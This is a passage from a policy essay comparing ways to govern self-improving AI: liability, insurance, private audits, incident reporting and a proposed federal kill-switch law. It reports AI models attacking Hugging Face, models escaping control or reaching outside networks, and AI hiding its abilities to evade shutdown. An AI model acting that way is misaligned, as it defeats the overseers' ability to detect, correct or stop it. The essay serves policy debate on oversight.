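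Liability works worst for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion starts a training run with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. If the run is likely to earn more than that, the company has a financial reason to go ahead. Liability also applies only after the harm, so it is no help if no one survives to bring a claim.

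Compulsory insurance would make companies pay some of the cost in advance. If an insurer estimated a 1% annual chance of a $2 billion claim, it would charge at least $20 million a year, and it might offer a discount to a company that let outsiders monitor its research agents. The company would then save money every year by being careful, even if nothing went wrong.

However, insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for self-improving AI. No insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss either. American law handles a similar problem in nuclear power by making operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a maximum. AI developers could form a similar pool, but it would not cover the worst cases, and someone training a model at home probably wouldn't buy a policy.

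### Dean Ball's case for private checks

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would begin with private verification instead of government standards. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published there in early 2026, he took self-improvement seriously but didn't claim to know where it would lead. He wrote that automated research might only bring noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four, or it might produce superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years.

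Ball thinks this uncertainty is a reason not to write detailed rules yet. Officials would probably design them badly and might make safety worse, and more advanced AI would soon change what good rules could look like. Ball therefore considers trusting the labs the best option available, though not blindly. SB 53 required companies to follow their own safety policies, but nobody independent checked whether they did. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a campaign group accused OpenAI of breaking that law, and the two sides had no trusted body to settle the dispute.

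Ball's model is financial auditing, in which private firms check public companies' accounts under government supervision, for less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Expert organisations could likewise verify AI developers' claims about safety and security and report their findings. This might not need a new law, because an insurer could make verification a condition of covering a lab. Ball discloses a small stake in a start-up that focuses on AI insurance.

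Ball also says this could fail if verifiers grow too close to the industry, become an expensive barrier to new companies or reduce the work to ticking boxes. Verifiers would also check only the promises a company has made, so a company could pass while training AI autonomously if it never promised to supervise its research agents.

Ball wrote this before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack strengthens the case for outside checks and weakens the case for relying on the labs until those checks exist. But it does not resolve Ball's main doubt, whether a legislature can write a good technical standard. SB 27's blank percentages and disputed way of counting operations suggest that the doubt was reasonable.

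### Reporting incidents and switching models off

An incident-reporting rule requires a company to tell the government when something has gone wrong. Complying takes little work, and the reports give officials evidence for other rules. But the rule works only if the company notices the incident and decides that it must be reported. Focal News reports Bonta as saying that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. Officials relying on news stories were probably missing most of what happened.

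Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, drew up the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to use those means, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

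Several events could trigger an order:

- An AI tries to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order.
- Its conduct leads to at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- People lose control of it.

The bill would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, in general, models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times SB 27's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size could fall below the $100 million threshold and escape the law, even as better algorithms made such models more dangerous.

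Officials can test a kill switch far more easily than they can verify a claim of human approval. Homeland Security could order a drill, time how long the company took to suspend a model, and check from outside that the model had stopped responding. California lawmakers want emergency shutdown plans too, KTVU reports. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier state bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down training. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

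A kill switch works only if officials know that its trigger has occurred, and they won't know if a model successfully hides its abilities. If a flawed model has helped train its successor before officials act, as may happen, they would have to find and suspend both. The switch also has no effect on stolen copies or downloaded open weights.

### What would each rule have to observe?

| Rule | What someone must observe | Whom it reaches | Who checks | Main weakness |
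|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cap (SB 27) | How a company divides its computing | About five developers | The company at first, independent evaluators from October 2028 | Companies choose how to count |
| Waiting period (SB 27) | Which model helped with research, and when its weights last changed | The same developers | The attorney general enforces it, but the regulator has no auditing power at first | Small models and outside researchers are exempt |
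| Compute ban (Scher) | Where chips are and what they are training | Anyone in a member state with a large enough run | Coalition inspectors and intelligence agencies | Secret projects and better algorithms |
| Research ban (Scher) | What researchers are working on | Researchers in member states | Governments, through interviews and informants | Ideas are easy to hide |
| Capability limit (OpenAI) | Scores on an agreed test | Labs that join | Not settled | Labs can improve what the test misses |
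| Liability | Harm and who caused it | Anyone a court can identify | Courts, after the harm | Damage can exceed what a company owns |
| Compulsory insurance | Whether a developer has cover and meets its terms | Developers the law names | Insurers | Too few past claims to set a price |
| Private verification (Ball) | Whether a company keeps its own promises | Labs that accept it or need it for insurance | Expert organisations | The company chooses its promises |
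| Incident reporting | Failures that the company has noticed | Mostly large developers | Government agencies | Companies may overlook or reclassify failures |
| Shutdown power | A trigger, and whether the model has stopped | Large developers | Homeland Security, under the Kill Switch Act | Copies outside the company keep running |

Of these rules, only the middle band of the Scher agreement requires proof that a person approved a training run. The others rely on evidence that varies in quality. An inspector can confirm within minutes that a hosted model is off, and can count the chips in a building in a day. Establishing how a company divided its computing last month takes longer, and establishing where an engineer got an idea may be impossible.

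The rules that are easiest to check mostly apply to large companies. SB 27 and the Kill Switch Act don't cover a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a gaming card, and the Scher agreement permits the run if it stays below 10^22 FLOP. That person could be held liable, but only after the model had hurt somebody and an investigator had traced it back to them. A research ban could apply earlier if the person was trying out new training methods, but the government would have to monitor what people do on their own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable even if it is.
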